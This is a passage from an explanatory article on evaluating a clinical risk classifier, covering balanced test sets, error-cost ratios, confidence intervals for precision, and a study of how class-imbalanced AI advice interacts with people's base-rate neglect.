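| Class counts after balancing | 200 high risk, 200 low risk, the latter chosen at random |
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates of use, temperature, one run per record |
| Exact prompt | "Read this clinic note. Will the patient need an unplanned hospital admission within 30 days? Answer only HIGH or LOW." |
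| Unusable answers | 10 of 400, counted as high risk because a nurse will review them |
| Assumed error costs | A missed admission is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review |
| Calibration | Not measured, because the model returned only labels |

The rule for unusable answers affects the results. If the evaluators counted all ten as low risk, sensitivity would fall to 87% and specificity would rise to 82%. If they dropped those ten patients, sensitivity would stay at about 90%, but the report would hide that the model gave no usable answer for 3% of the high-risk patients.

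Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, the nurse would review 221, of whom 27 would need admission. Three others who needed admission would get no review. If a missed admission counts as 20 and an unnecessary review as 1, the errors total 254. The total would be 600 if the nurse reviewed nobody and 970 if she reviewed everybody, so the model is useful despite being less accurate than the majority-class baseline.

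A clinic that disagrees with the 20:1 ratio can use the same counts. Compared with reviewing nobody, the model finds 27 more cases but adds 194 unnecessary reviews, so it is better only if a missed case is more than about 7 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Compared with reviewing everybody, it avoids 776 unnecessary reviews but misses three cases, so it is better unless a missed case is more than about 259 times as bad. Authors who don't want to choose one ratio could report this range.

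The interval for precision at the clinic takes one more step, because both sensitivity and specificity are estimates. With n₁ high-risk and n₀ low-risk patients in the test set, an evaluator can divide and multiply the odds that a high-risk label is correct by

exp(1.96 × √[(1−Se) / (n₁·Se) + Sp / (n₀·(1−Sp))])

For model G, this factor is 1.32 and the odds are 0.139. The interval for the odds is therefore 0.105 to 0.184, which corresponds to a precision of 10% to 16%.

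This interval leaves out uncertainty about the prevalence, which can matter as much. Precision would be 8% if only 2% of the clinic's patients needed admission, and 16% if 4% did. The interval also leaves out differences between the patients at the two sites, which can change sensitivity and specificity. For this reason, EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition* recommends reporting how severe the condition was in the patients who had it and what alternative diagnoses the others had. The clinic should check the projection on its own records before relying on it.

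### The case for and against balanced test sets

Balanced test sets make it practical to measure how well a model detects a rare class. At 3% prevalence, a random sample would need about 6,700 records to include 200 high-risk patients, which is expensive if a doctor has to read and label each one. A model also can't get high accuracy on a balanced set by giving every patient the same answer.

However, other scores from a balanced set can badly mislead a clinic. In the test, 82% of Model G's high-risk labels are correct, but only 12% would be correct at the clinic. Its bias toward high risk also looks slight in the test, where 50% of patients are high risk and it flags 55%. At the clinic, it would flag about seven times as many patients as are high risk.

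Calibration measured directly on a balanced set is misleading too. A model whose probabilities were exactly right for the clinic, where 3% of patients are high risk, would seem to underestimate risk on the balanced set, where half the patients are high risk.

When researchers have used a method to address class imbalance, appraisers using PROBAST+AI ask whether the evaluation used data without that correction. A "no" indicates possible bias but doesn't automatically invalidate the study. This seems sensible, because the objection to evaluating on corrected data applies fully to accuracy, precision and calibration taken directly from a balanced set, but much less to recall for each class, provided that the evaluators sampled patients at random within each class.

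Evaluators can often avoid an even split. In the example, the hospital's records already show who needed admission, so discarding 4,600 low-risk patients saves only the cost of running the model on them. Nearly all the uncertainty in model G's precision at the clinic comes from the small number of low-risk patients. With 1,200 of them instead of 200 and the same specificity, the interval for precision would narrow from 10–16% to 11–14%, and the one for sensitivity would stay the same. The best test set here would contain every high-risk patient and as many low-risk patients as the budget allows. An even split makes more sense when each reference label is expensive and missed cases are the main concern.

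### How class bias affects the people who use a model

A biased model can also change how people judge patients. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on how class imbalance in an AI's training data interacts with base-rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is.

The participants were 46 adults in the UK, most with little medical expertise. They used ten non-specific symptoms to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

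The advice came from two random forests, which are conventional machine-learning models rather than language models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. The researchers showed 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each model, so both appeared 50% accurate and differed mainly in the kinds of mistakes they made.

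| | Model trained on balanced data | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, advice right: switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right, advice wrong: kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

Participants rejected the dengue-heavy model's wrong advice more often, but they also rejected most of its correct advice. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the systematic errors and stopped relying on the model.

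Even so, the model's bias influenced their answers. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by about 58%. The answers participants gave before seeing the advice also shifted over time, toward dengue with the dengue-heavy model and away from it with the balanced model. The researchers conclude that the AI's bias and base-rate neglect reinforced each other.

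That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they had not ignored its rarity. Their answers may have shifted toward dengue because they kept seeing it suggested, and von Felten and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring on the advice could explain part of the pattern. The two models' cases also involved different patients. The low rate of switching may partly reflect good judgement, since people who have just learned that dengue is very rare have reason to doubt a tool that keeps diagnosing it. The study used synthetic patients and lay participants, so doctors working with language models might respond differently.

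Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data. Balancing would not remove the problem in practice, because a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease treats dengue as a third of all cases and would still diagnose it far too often in Europe.

Another option is to give users separate figures for each class, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show them which advice to doubt. If participants had known how often the model was right when it suggested dengue and how often when it suggested a cold, they could have discounted only the dengue advice. The experiment did not test this, but von Felten and colleagues cite earlier research in which base-rate neglect was reduced by icon arrays, which are grids of symbols that show how many people in a group have a condition. For model G, the clinic could tell its nurse that about 12 of every 100 patients flagged for review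 will need admission, as will about 4 of every 1,000 patients not flagged.
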